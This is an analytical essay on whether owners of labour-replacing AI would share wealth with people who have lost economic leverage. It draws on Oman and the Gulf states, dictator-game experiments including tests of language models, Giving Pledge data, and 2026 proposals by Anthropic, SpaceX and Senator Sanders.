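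I think the evidence contradicts the simple version of the resource curse, in which rulers always neglect people whose work they don't need. It also doesn't support the idea that wealth alone makes rulers generous. Drago and Laine add that AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries, army and ports, and AI could replace them too.

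### Generosity and threat in the Gulf

Eibl and Hertog think rulers of oil states become generous when a mass movement threatens to take over the central government, an idea they got from Oman. When oil money began to arrive there in the 1960s, Sultan Said refused to spend it on his people. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated the people there. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

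A rebellion that began in the south of Oman in 1965 turned openly Marxist and set out to free the whole country. By 1970 a second group was organising young people in the cities. In July of that year, Qaboos overthrew his father, the sultan, with British support. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Confidential British reports describe Qaboos as convinced that the country's stability depended on rapid development. Oil revenue allowed him to spend heavily on the army as well as on schools, and he had defeated the southern rebels by 1976.

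The story supports Eibl and Hertog's theory, since the rebel threat gave the regime a reason to provide, but the ruler's own views mattered too. Said faced much the same rebels and had the same oil, yet he still refused to build schools. His son Qaboos did provide, and years before the coup he was already complaining in private that his father was cut off from the people.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog studied oil-rich and oil-poor countries. They used expert ratings to identify when a country faced a serious movement against its political system. They compared each threatened country with a weighted mix of unthreatened ones, chosen to match its course before the threat. In oil-rich countries, movements aimed at the central government led to more equal access to health care and education over the next 15 years. Secondary school enrolment ended up 15 percentage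 points higher than it would otherwise have been. They found no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, or where rebels wanted to secede.

The main result held when Eibl and Hertog left out the Middle East and North Africa, though it was somewhat weaker for equal education. It seems to apply only to threats from left-wing movements, which are the most likely to demand welfare. But countries don't come under threat at random, and the number of cases is small. Eibl and Hertog also didn't test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less than rulers of countries without oil. Their findings therefore show that threats can make rulers more generous, but are far from showing that rulers are generous only when threatened.

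Saudi Arabia is a more recent example. In February and March 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on things like housing, public jobs and benefits. Oil had been expensive before the uprisings began, so the money alone can't explain why he acted then. In September 2016, after a long fall in the oil price, the government cut allowances for public employees. It restored them in April 2017, saying its finances had improved. Fear of discontent may have contributed to that decision too, but a recovering budget would also explain it.

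Rulers may not be able to keep the peace with small payments. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but giving away a small share can start one. Direct payments to people, such as Alaska's yearly dividend to its residents, prevent conflict more effectively than payments to local governments. An indifferent ruler who could prevent revolt by force would have even less reason to try a small payment first.

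Oman's experience after the rebels' defeat is more encouraging. The left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government has kept providing generous services since. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programmes are hard to reverse because cutting them gives people something to unite against.

Drago and Laine don't expect such generosity to last under labour-replacing AI. They argue that rulers would still have no economic reason to provide, that a government which buys off its people can later go back to repressing them, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones would keep revolts from becoming a threat. More than forty years of Omani welfare count against their claim that such arrangements are unstable. But a new revolt has always remained possible in Oman. In Acemoglu's terms, q fell after 1976 but did not reach zero, so the Omani case doesn't show what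 a ruler would do if revolt were impossible.

Gulf governments give citizens most of the benefits, even though their economies would stop without foreign workers. Foreigners make up roughly nine-tenths of Qatar's residents and more than two-thirds of Kuwait's, and they do most of the building, cleaning and driving. Many get low wages and only a temporary right to stay. If rulers simply provided for the people whose work they needed, migrant workers would be among the best treated people in the Gulf.

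Gulf states need migrants as a group, but individual migrants have little leverage. Their right to live in the country usually depends on having a job, and a government can deport people who strike and admit others in their place. Rulers can't replace citizens so easily, and citizens' discontent is more dangerous to a ruling family. Rulers may also feel more obligation to their own people. If so, the Gulf example suggests a poor outlook for people in countries that own little AI, who would be foreigners to the owners and, unlike the migrants, would have no labour to sell.

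### People in rich countries who cannot work

Rich democracies provide the best evidence against the intelligence curse, because they already spend a great deal on people who do no paid work. Trammell and Ho point out that taxpayers can sustain this spending even if the recipients have no leverage over them. If one rich citizen evades his taxes, the others fund the courts that force him to comply, and they keep paying because the courts would force them to comply too. The philanthropic equilibrium among robot owners would work the same way.

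Pensions are the largest example, and the usual economic explanation barely explains them. Pensions and health care for the old are among the largest items in rich countries' budgets. A government that cared only about financial returns would spend freely on children and hardly at all on people in their eighties.

Pensioners' votes and working relatives explain more of why states provide for them. Older people tend to vote at higher rates than the young, and many workers would have to support their parents themselves if the state didn't. Most retired people also paid taxes or contributions for decades, so a pension feels owed to them. A generation that had never had the chance to work would not have that history of contributing.

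Children can't vote, but their parents can, and the state expects the children to become taxpayers. If children were never going to work, the state would lose its financial reason to school them, but their parents would still vote. This suggests that schools might survive automation in a functioning democracy, though perhaps with less emphasis on preparing pupils for jobs.

Support for people born with severe disabilities is the hardest to explain by incentives. Many of them will never do paid work, and they are too few to swing most elections. Self-interest can explain some of the support, because voters might have a disabled child or become disabled themselves. But voters who are past having children and have no disabled relatives gain very little from supporting people who were born disabled. If they do so anyway, some of their motive is probably concern for the people themselves. National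 budgets can't show how much this concern contributes, because they reflect all voters' motives combined.

These groups all have allies who work, and under labour-replacing AI those allies would have lost their economic leverage too. But people without work would be most of the electorate, so they would be in a stronger position than pensioners are now, as long as elections still counted. Scott Alexander suggests in another Astral Codex Ten essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, that voters who oppose wealth taxes today might change their minds. They accept great fortunes partly because capitalism drives growth, and might be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". If taxes kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate, large fortunes would shrink as a share of total wealth until people were roughly equal. Alexander thinks this outcome is quite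 likely if governments keep control of the AI. He suggests they could require AI systems to obey the government over the companies that built them.

Acemoglu and Robinson's work gives a reason to be less confident. In their model, a poor majority with the vote raises taxes until the losses from taxation outweigh its gains, and it chooses a higher tax when the elite has a larger share of income. Full automation would therefore give voters their strongest reason yet to tax the owners, who would then have more reason than ever to escape the voters' control. A modest basic income might be safer than a large one, since owners who would not fight over 1% of their income might well fight over half of it.

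## How much do people give when the recipient can do nothing in return?

National budgets mix goodwill with other motives. Economists have tried to isolate it in the laboratory with a pair of simple games.

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player a sum such as $10 and asks her to offer part of it to a stranger. If the stranger accepts, each keeps their share. If he refuses, both get nothing. The dictator game is the same except that the stranger can't refuse, so he has no leverage.

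### Offers with and without a veto

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, players offered strangers 40% of the money, and the strangers rejected 16% of offers. When the sum was larger, players offered a smaller share and the strangers rejected fewer offers.

Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined results from 131 papers on the dictator game and used regression to estimate how features of the experiments, such as the size of the sum, affected giving. Dictators gave 28% on average. About a third gave nothing, and about one in six gave exactly half. Those who gave anything therefore gave a little over 40% on average, so the overall average is a poor guide to what individual dictators gave.

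Without the veto, the stranger's share falls by about 12 percentage points, to 28%. The games don't neatly separate the original share into 12 points due to leverage and 28 due to goodwill, because a player with no goodwill may still make a large offer to avoid rejection. Suppose that strangers accept almost every offer of $4 out of $10 but reject half of all offers of $2. A player who cares only about money will offer $4, because she expects to keep about $6 that way, but only $4 on average if she offers $2.

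The veto also works partly because people care about fairness. A stranger who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a player who knew this would offer no more. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite would concede nothing to a threat like the veto, which destroys everything (μ = 1). Real people reject insulting offers even when they lose money by doing so, which suggests that a population able to strike or revolt has more leverage than the model implies. But a sense of fairness would not help people whose refusal did the owners no harm.

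The two averages also come from different players in different laboratories. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments with both games, mentions only three studies that compared the games across countries. The 12-point gap is therefore a rough estimate.

### What changes a dictator's gift

Dictators give less when nobody can find out what they did. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) gave most dictators an envelope with ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. Each dictator went behind a screen, kept ten of the twenty pieces and sealed the rest for the stranger. A few envelopes held only blank slips, so a stranger who got no money couldn't be sure that his dictator was selfish. Nearly two thirds of the dictators left no money.

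People also give less when they can take instead. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator a further $5 to divide. In the usual version, 71% of dictators gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something, and when they could take all $5, only 10% did. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?*, found a similar effect and suspected that many dictators give because they think they are expected to. Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of the option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked its data in 2014 and concluded that the option does reduce giving. The owner of an automated economy would nearly always have this option, since he could take over land or energy that other people were using.

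People give less when they feel they have earned the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, 2002), dictators earned their money by answering exam questions. More than two thirds of them gave nothing, and this rose to about 95% when the experimenters also guaranteed anonymity. Most owners of AI companies will presumably feel they earned their fortunes too.

People give more when the recipient is needier. *Altruism in Anonymous Dictator Games* (Eckel and Grossman, 1996) reports that students gave about 10% of their money to another anonymous student, but about 30% when the recipient was the American Red Cross. People with no work and no income would be much needier than the students who receive money in most experiments.

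Engel found that people in dictator games give away a smaller share of larger sums. But if the sum grew a hundredfold and the share given fell by half, the recipient would still get 50 times as much.

A simple model relates these gifts to *w*, the weight that a power holder gives to other people's welfare. Suppose that doubling a person's money does them the same amount of good however much they have, and that the recipients, taken as a group, have nothing else. An owner who gives away a share *g* then chooses it to maximise

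ln(1 − g) + w × ln(g)

The owner's best choice is to give a share g = w / (1 + w). A gift of 28% corresponds to a *w* of about 0.39. An owner with a *w* of only 0.01 would give about 1%, which is more than the 0.64% that would provide everyone with $10,000 a year after hundredfold growth. But the model implies that anyone with even slight goodwill gives something to people who have nothing, which we can check against what billionaires have given to such people.

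### How much billionaires give

Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million of Amazon stock in 2026, according to John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*. That was less than 0.3% of his stake. The $629 million doesn't include any gifts of cash or other assets.

The best-documented group of rich donors are those who have signed the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched in 2010. Signatories promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. The promise is public but isn't legally binding, and the organisers don't track who keeps it.

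Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) tried to track signatories' giving in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, written for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank. They divided each signatory's known gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signatory's remaining wealth. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 are alive and still billionaires. Together they have given away 17.8% by this measure. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, has passed half.

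The 17.8% implies total gifts of about $197 billion, most of which came from two signatories, Buffett (about $55 billion) and the Gateses (about $58 billion). Without them, the figure would be roughly 12%.

The signatories who have died did better. Collins and colleagues counted 22 in the United States, who gave away an average of 43% of their wealth, in life or through their estates. Eight gave at least half. One of them, Chuck Feeney, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. Some of the other estates are still unsettled, so these figures may rise.

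Yearly rates are harder to work out. Thirteen signatories were among America's fifty largest donors in 2024, and they gave or promised $9.3 billion that year, or 0.55% of the $1.7 trillion held by all the American signatories who are still billionaires. The true rate is higher because other signatories also gave. Spreading the original signatories' $197 billion over fifteen years gives about 1.5% of their present wealth a year. This estimate is inflated by large gifts that some of them made before 2010, but it is also lowered by using their present wealth, since they were less rich for most of the period.

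Meanwhile, the 32 fortunes nearly quadrupled. Collins and colleagues put the growth at almost 19% a year, but that ignores compounding, and the correct rate is about 9%. They conclude that the pledge is "unfulfillable" because the signatories' wealth grows faster than they give it away. This would matter less to people who depended on the gifts, because a donor who gives 1.5% a year of a growing fortune gives more each year, even if they never give away half of it.

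*Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) reports that the Giving Pledge responded to the study by saying it relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The complaint about foundations is wrong, since gifts to them make up most of what Collins and colleagues count. The complaint about incomplete data is fair. Collins and colleagues admit that they can't trace donations made through private companies or through donor-advised funds, which hold money until the donor picks a charity. Living signatories can also still fulfill the pledge through their wills.

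Signatories are a self-selected group, about 13% of American billionaires, but not signing doesn't show that someone is ungenerous. Fortune (2026) cites Forbes estimates that George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with Buffett's 30%.

Enthusiasm for the Giving Pledge has faded. It attracted 96 signatories in its first two years but only four in 2026, according to a CNN report relayed by Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) after Buffett's death that December. Dario Amodei has not signed, though he and Anthropic's other founders say they plan to give away 80% of their stakes. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen signatories to withdraw. The economist Tyler Cowen welcomes the decline in *Good Riddance to the ‘Giving Pledge’* (2026) and suggests that some billionaires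 may be reinvesting in their companies instead. Today that could benefit other people through jobs and cheaper products, but if AI replaced labour, it would bring them no wages.

### Who receives the money

The original signatories have given about $206 billion in all, and Collins and colleagues estimate that 80% of it went to the donors' own private foundations. American law requires a foundation to pay out only about 5% of its assets each year. The living signatories' foundations paid out more, a median of 9.2% in 2023, but they still held $120 billion.

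When rich donors give directly, they favour universities, medical centres, museums and concert halls. A new cancer hospital may do a great deal of good, but it doesn't cover people's living costs, such as rent. At least 24 of the 57 original signatories give most of their money to institutions they founded themselves, many of which bear their names.

Some of the money reaches very poor people. The Gates Foundation, which concentrates on global health, plans to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year until it closes in 2045. Marc Benioff, the founder of the software company Salesforce, has paid for housing for homeless people. In both cases, the donor chose whom to help, and nobody else had a claim on the money.

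### If a few owners held nearly everything

Suppose a few owners held practically all the world's wealth, worth four times a year's output, roughly today's ratio. If they gave away 1% of their wealth each year, they would give 4% of output. The table shows what different rates of giving would provide if the money were split equally among 8.2 billion people.

| Share of wealth given each year | Share of world output | Per person today | After tenfold growth | After hundredfold growth |
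|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Bezos's Amazon stock in 2026, at most) | 1.2% | $190 | $1,900 | $19,000 |
| 0.55% (known gifts by US signatories in 2024) | 2.2% | $340 | $3,400 | $34,000 |
| 1.5% (original signatories, rough average) | 6% | $940 | $9,400 | $94,000 |
| 5% (a very generous donor) | 20% | $3,100 | $31,000 | $310,000 |

At today's output, none of these rates would keep people out of poverty. After hundredfold growth, even the lowest would provide everyone with nearly $20,000 a year. So giving at the rates of today's billionaires might be enough in a very rich world, but not during the transition to one.

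The table's figures are optimistic because they count every dollar as reaching the people who need it. If only a tenth did, and the rest went to museums or stayed in foundations, the 0.55% rate would provide $3,400 a person after hundredfold growth. Wealth might also be worth less relative to output. If capital earned all income and returned 100% a year, it would be worth one year's output, and every figure in the table would fall by three quarters.

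The chance that nobody gives also depends on the number of owners. If one person owned everything and behaved like a randomly chosen dictator in a laboratory dictator game, the chance that he gave nothing would be about one in three. With three such owners deciding independently, the chance that all of them gave nothing would be about one in 27. But real owners would not be independent, because they would know each other and share a culture. A fashion for not giving could spread among them, as Thiel hopes it will.

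### From students and billionaires to future owners

Most dictators in these experiments are students, who give less than older adults, according to Engel. They are also dividing pocket money that an experimenter has just handed them. Buffett sees his own fortune as a little like that money. One reason he has given for giving it away is that markets reward the rich out of proportion to their skill. An owner who believed he had earned all his wealth would be closer to the dictators who earned their money and kept it.

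The very rich also sacrifice less by giving than a student does. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised more than 99% of his wealth and added that his family would "give up nothing we need or want". This is the best reason to expect more giving from future owners than from participants in dictator games. It also makes the present record look worse, because most billionaires could give far more without noticing any difference in how they live.

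Giving by today's billionaires also doesn't measure goodwill alone, because the public still has leverage over them. Voters can raise their taxes, and a reputation for generosity may make that less likely. Collins and colleagues quote a description of American philanthropy as a bargain in which the rich give back and the public lets them stay rich. The government also pays for part of each gift through tax deductions, which Collins and colleagues estimate can return as much as 74 cents of every dollar to the richest donors. If the public could no longer tax or regulate the owners, these incentives would disappear, and owners might give less than billionaires do now, even if they were just as kind.

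### Language models in the dictator game

If AI systems came to hold the power, human generosity would be a poor guide to theirs. Several research groups have had large language models play the dictator game, and most of the models gave more than people do.

In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested eight models from different companies. Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, they wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions, and they ran each one ten times. Most models usually split the money equally. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen was more inclined to keep money for itself. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT and DeepSeek gave more than human players, but in that study Qwen did too.

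Some of the results are unstable in ways that a human donor's giving would not be. Gemini gave away far more when Einwiller and colleagues called the currency "BTC" than when they called it "Bitcoin". In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more after the researchers induced sadness in them, as people tend to, but other models responded less consistently. All eight models that Einwiller and colleagues tested were small or already old, so their experiments are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

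A more basic problem is that a language model has no use for ten dollars. A student who gives away $3 has $3 less to spend, but a chatbot that writes "I would give $5" gives up nothing. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no self-interest, or may treat an equal split as the safe answer. None of these experiments tests what an AI system would do if it needed energy and computing power for its own goals and had to give some of them up.

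Developers also have a reason, for now, to make their models generous. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 participants, who judged every split favouring the dictator more harshly when a language model made it than when a person did. A company that sells AI to the public has to care about such judgements as long as the public's money matters to it.

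A model's generosity is also easy to change. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave 46.4% under neutral instructions but only 22.1% when told to be selfish. They then identified features of the model's internal activity that differed between generous and selfish conditions. Strengthening or weakening these features pushed the model towards an equal split or towards giving nothing, with no change to its instructions. This also changed its behaviour in other games but barely affected its answers to reasoning questions. *Social Priors* (2026) likewise reports that models made more prosocial gave more on average to a user of an AI assistant, even when the user could not repay them, although results for the antisocial models varied between training runs. Someone with access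 to a model's internals might therefore be able to make it less generous while leaving its other abilities largely intact.

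## How far would a universal income from AI owners reach?

In October 2026, Anthropic and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, each promised to give away shares worth billions of dollars. AI company leaders had talked for years about paying everyone an income, but they usually didn't say how much it would be or who would pay. The new promises are specific enough to calculate their value per person.

### What AI leaders have proposed

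Musk predicts a "universal high income". The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) quotes him as saying that AI and robots will make work optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15. He also predicts that people will have no need to save money because there will be no poverty. In these remarks, he does not say who would pay. An income of $30,000 for every American would cost about $10 trillion a year, nearly a third of what the United States now produces.

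Amodei's proposal is more cautious. In an essay that BIEN quotes, he writes that if AI permanently and greatly reduces the demand for labour, a "significant fraction of the labor force" will probably need long-term income support. He suggests governments could fund a UBI by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

A tax on AI companies alone would not raise much yet. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A tax on operating profit would have collected nothing from it that quarter. Even a 10% tax on its revenue would raise about $6.8 billion a year at that pace, or $20 for each American. Amodei's tax could pay for a UBI only if AI companies became far more profitable, or if "relevant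 companies" included much more of the economy.

BIEN reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed UBI payments would not be enough. He now prefers public wealth funds, which would give citizens a stake in the AI economy, or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone some computing power to use or sell. Like the schemes that Growiec and colleagues favour, either could let people's income grow with the economy. But a right to computing power has value only as long as the data centre's operator honours it.

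### Anthropic's fund

On 18 October, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. According to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the fund would be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. It could donate to charities, pay "specific populations" directly or help workers affected by AI, but it could not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. Each time Anthropic's value rose by 50%, the board could add another 2% of the shares.

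Anthropic describes this as "a structure that increases the stake as the company grows", but growth allows the board to add shares without requiring it to.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83 and closed that day at $97.17. This valued the company at about $1.8 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch, says the fund has received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion. That would mean the stockholders had approved it, though UA.News doesn't mention a vote.

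If the fund shared $80 billion equally among about 342 million Americans, each would get a one-time payment of roughly $230. If it instead paid out 4% of its value each year to make the money last, each would get about $9 a year. At a company value of $2 trillion, which Anthropic briefly reached on its first day, the figures would be $290 and $12. Sharing the $80 billion among everyone on Earth would give each person about $10 once, or 40 cents a year.

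The fund could become much larger. If Anthropic's value grew tenfold from the $1.5 trillion implied by its offer price, and the board added 2% of the shares after every 50% rise, the fund would hold 15% of the company and could pay each American about $260 a year. After hundredfold growth, it would hold 27% and could pay each American about $4,700 a year, or each person in the world $200. Even under these very favourable assumptions, one such fund would not provide $10,000 a year for every American, although several large companies with similar funds might do so together.

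Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, counting earlier pledges by its founders and employees. At the first day's closing value, those shares would be worth about $360 billion, enough to pay each American $42 a year. But most of this money is not meant to provide anyone with an income. Employees choose which causes to support, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good.

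The fund also needs a way to turn shares into cash. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, a Swedish report from October, Anthropic had not explained how. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, so it is unlikely to have much profit to hand out soon. The fund would probably have to sell shares, so its payments would depend on the share price.

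### SpaceX shares for American children

Musk replied the same day, recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. On 19 October he wrote that he would give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027, and that this would be "the first of many". At that day's price, the gift would have been worth close to $11 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*.

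On 25 November, SpaceX also promised to put one new share into every "currently active" Trump Account, a type of investment account for children that the US government launched in July, and said Musk would match it. SpaceX planned to transfer its shares in December, and Musk's would follow after mid-June 2027, when a rule against selling or transferring his stock expires, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*.

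With SpaceX trading at about $127 a share, each child's two shares would be worth about $254. At a 4% payout, they would yield about $10 a year, almost the same as Anthropic's fund could pay each American. A child would need nearly 2,000 shares to draw $10,000 a year. Giving that many to each of 73 million children would take more than ten times as many shares as SpaceX has.

Musk thinks the shares could become far more valuable. *One from the company and one from me personally* (Roy, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that SpaceX would be worth about a million times the current global economy if it made life multiplanetary and harnessed a millionth of the Sun's energy. Each share would then be worth more than $9 billion. He called these goals "absurdly difficult", so they are not a reliable way to pay for food.

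The gift would not replace a lost wage. Adults get nothing, and children can't withdraw the money until they are 18. Even then they can spend it only on certain things, such as tuition, a business or a deposit on a home, according to Mint's *SpaceX to donate one share each to active Trump Accounts*. A mother who lost her job to AI in 2027 could not use her three-year-old's shares until the 2040s.

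It is also unclear which children will receive the shares. The government has opened most of the roughly 70 million accounts automatically, and International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* (2026) notes that SpaceX has not said whether a parent must claim an account before it counts as active. A child generally needs a US Social Security number to have an account but does not need to be a citizen. Khan's *‘Every Child In America’* reports that SpaceX calls the gift a forward-looking commitment, subject to risks and uncertainties.

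The children would at least own these shares. After the transfer, Musk could not take them back if he changed his mind, whereas Anthropic would still control its fund. But a child with two shares has no real say in how SpaceX is run, and SpaceX can reduce her portion of the company by issuing more shares.

### The Sanders bill

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking a much larger stake by law. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion. It would at first pay out 5% a year, or about $1,000 to each American.

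That is roughly a hundred times what Anthropic's fund could pay each person. But the companies' total value would have to grow tenfold for the dividend to reach $10,000, which is still a modest income. The same money divided among everyone in the world would give each person about $43 a year.

If the AI companies' value fell, a fund that owned half their stock would lose money too, so McNeal is wrong that only the companies would bear the loss. A crash could shrink the dividend just when people needed it, unless the government topped it up. The $7 trillion is also uncertain, because investors might pay less for AI shares if they expected the tax.

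A commission of seven people would manage the fund. The president would choose them from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commission could also block company decisions that would hurt the public. Americans would thus receive money and some control over the companies, but both would depend on elections continuing to matter.

Sanders's bill has little chance of passing soon, but President Trump has shown interest in a similar idea. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) reports that Trump planned to meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". The table compares the proposals. Its figure for Anthropic assumes the fund would share its money equally among Americans, which Anthropic has not promised.

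| Proposal | Value per person | Who decides | Who would benefit | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's tax-funded UBI | No amount given | A government | People who can't earn enough, or all citizens | A later government |
| Altman's wealth fund or computing power | No amount given | A government, or the owners of the computers | Citizens | A later government, or the owners |
| Anthropic's fund | About $9 a year | Anthropic | Anyone Anthropic chooses, perhaps including people abroad | Anthropic |
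| SpaceX shares | $254 in stock, once | SpaceX and Musk | Children with US accounts | SpaceX and Musk, until they transfer the shares |
| Sanders bill | About $1,000 a year | A commission set up by law | Americans | Congress |

People in poor countries do badly under all of these proposals. They cannot vote in the United States, and only some who have lived there have a Trump Account. Anthropic could send them money, but it has not said it will.

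### Why owners say they would share

BIEN thinks AI leaders want a basic income to keep up demand for their products and to keep politics stable, though neither reason appears in the statements it quotes. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, makes the argument about demand himself, and expects AI leaders to realise that they need customers with enough money to buy what AI produces.

The prospect of getting the money back through sales gives a single company very little reason to be generous. If it receives 5% of what people spend and gives them $100, it gets back only $5. If all the owners together give $100, they get it all back, but they also have to hand over $100 worth of goods. If those goods cost $60 in energy, materials and machine time, the owners end up $60 worse off than if they had given and produced nothing.

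The argument is stronger in a slump, when factories stand idle and making more goods costs little. That could well happen in the early years of automation. But once owners can switch their machines to making what they want for themselves, such as data centres or rockets, they no longer need other people to buy things.

Fear of unrest also gives owners a reason to share. The AI Pledge for Humanity has more than 1,000 signatories, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They warn that "abundance without distribution becomes instability" and publicly promise to put a meaningful part of any AI-related earnings towards winning a universal basic income, though the pledge does not specify an amount.

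Americans have grown more worried about AI, and they can still do something about it. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Los Angeles Times, 71% of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. AI owners who hope to avoid heavy taxes or limits on data centres therefore have good reason to look generous now.

Politicians have even more reason to make offers. In September 2026, Trump promised every American adult $5,000 if his party kept control of Congress in November, as The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026) reports. That is about twenty times what each American would get if Anthropic paid out its entire fund. Democrats then swept the elections, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026), so the condition was not met. Promising money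 costs much less than paying it, but Trump would have had no need to make this promise to people who couldn't vote.

Reputation also matters to companies. Quinn reports in *Musk Doubles SpaceX Share Offer to US Kids* that analysts see the SpaceX gift partly as a charm offensive and partly as a way to attract a new generation of small investors. SpaceX announced the gift the day regulators approved its plan for up to a million satellites to power AI computing in orbit, and it will need other government approvals. Anthropic has customers to please and employees who could work elsewhere. An owner who needed no customers, employees or permits would lose these reasons to be generous, although he might still care what other owners thought of him.

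The owners mostly cite conviction as their reason. SpaceX says the next generation of Americans should share in owning a company that is building the infrastructure of the future. Anthropic says technology companies often promise their executives more stock as the company grows, but that it is instead "directing that equity to the public benefit", in a statement quoted by The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Distribute a Financial Gift* (2026). The AI Pledge for Humanity argues that everyone has a right to a share because AI learned from what everyone wrote, drew and discovered.

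Of these motives, I expect only conviction would stay about as strong if people lost their leverage. An owner who thinks the public helped create AI would have just as much reason to think so after the public stopped working. But the pledges, like today's philanthropy, mix conviction with other motives.

One partial test is whether owners give to people who can't affect them. The SpaceX gift does poorly, because it covers only children living in or connected with the country whose government regulates SpaceX. If belief in a common inheritance were the main motive, it would be odd to stop at the border, since people all over the world produced the writing that AI learned from. The same objection applies to the Sanders bill. Anthropic's fund could do better, but we won't know until it starts spending.

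The AI Pledge for Humanity also argues that a UBI would give workers more bargaining power, because an unconditional income lets people refuse bad jobs. That is a good argument today, but it would no longer apply once employers had no jobs to offer.

### Protection for the public or for the companies?

Some critics object to shared ownership even if it pays well. Zuckerman warns that a public fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition. If each American received $1,000 a year from AI profits, a law that halved those profits would cost each person about $500 a year. Voters might then oppose safety rules they would otherwise support, and a government might try to keep out cheaper foreign rivals.

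Norway has avoided much of this problem. Its oil fund, as Zuckerman notes, spreads its money over thousands of companies around the world, so no single company has much influence over Norwegian politics. An American AI fund could do the same by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares in other kinds of companies. But it would then have less control over the AI companies, and that control is half of what Sanders wants. It would also gain less if AI took over most of the economy.

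Sanders would presumably reply to Zuckerman that owners can also say no. He wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, and a commission with half the stock could do that even if it cost the fund some money. It is hard to predict whether the commission would. Voters who already had good incomes might well accept a smaller dividend for more safety, but people who relied on the dividend for food would find that much harder.

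Critics of Anthropic's fund worry more about who controls it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC. Each founder who remains has one vote on how to use them. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. Dagens PS quotes a complaint from The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic has not published the documents the trust operates under. People hoping to receive money from the fund would have no vote in any of these bodies.

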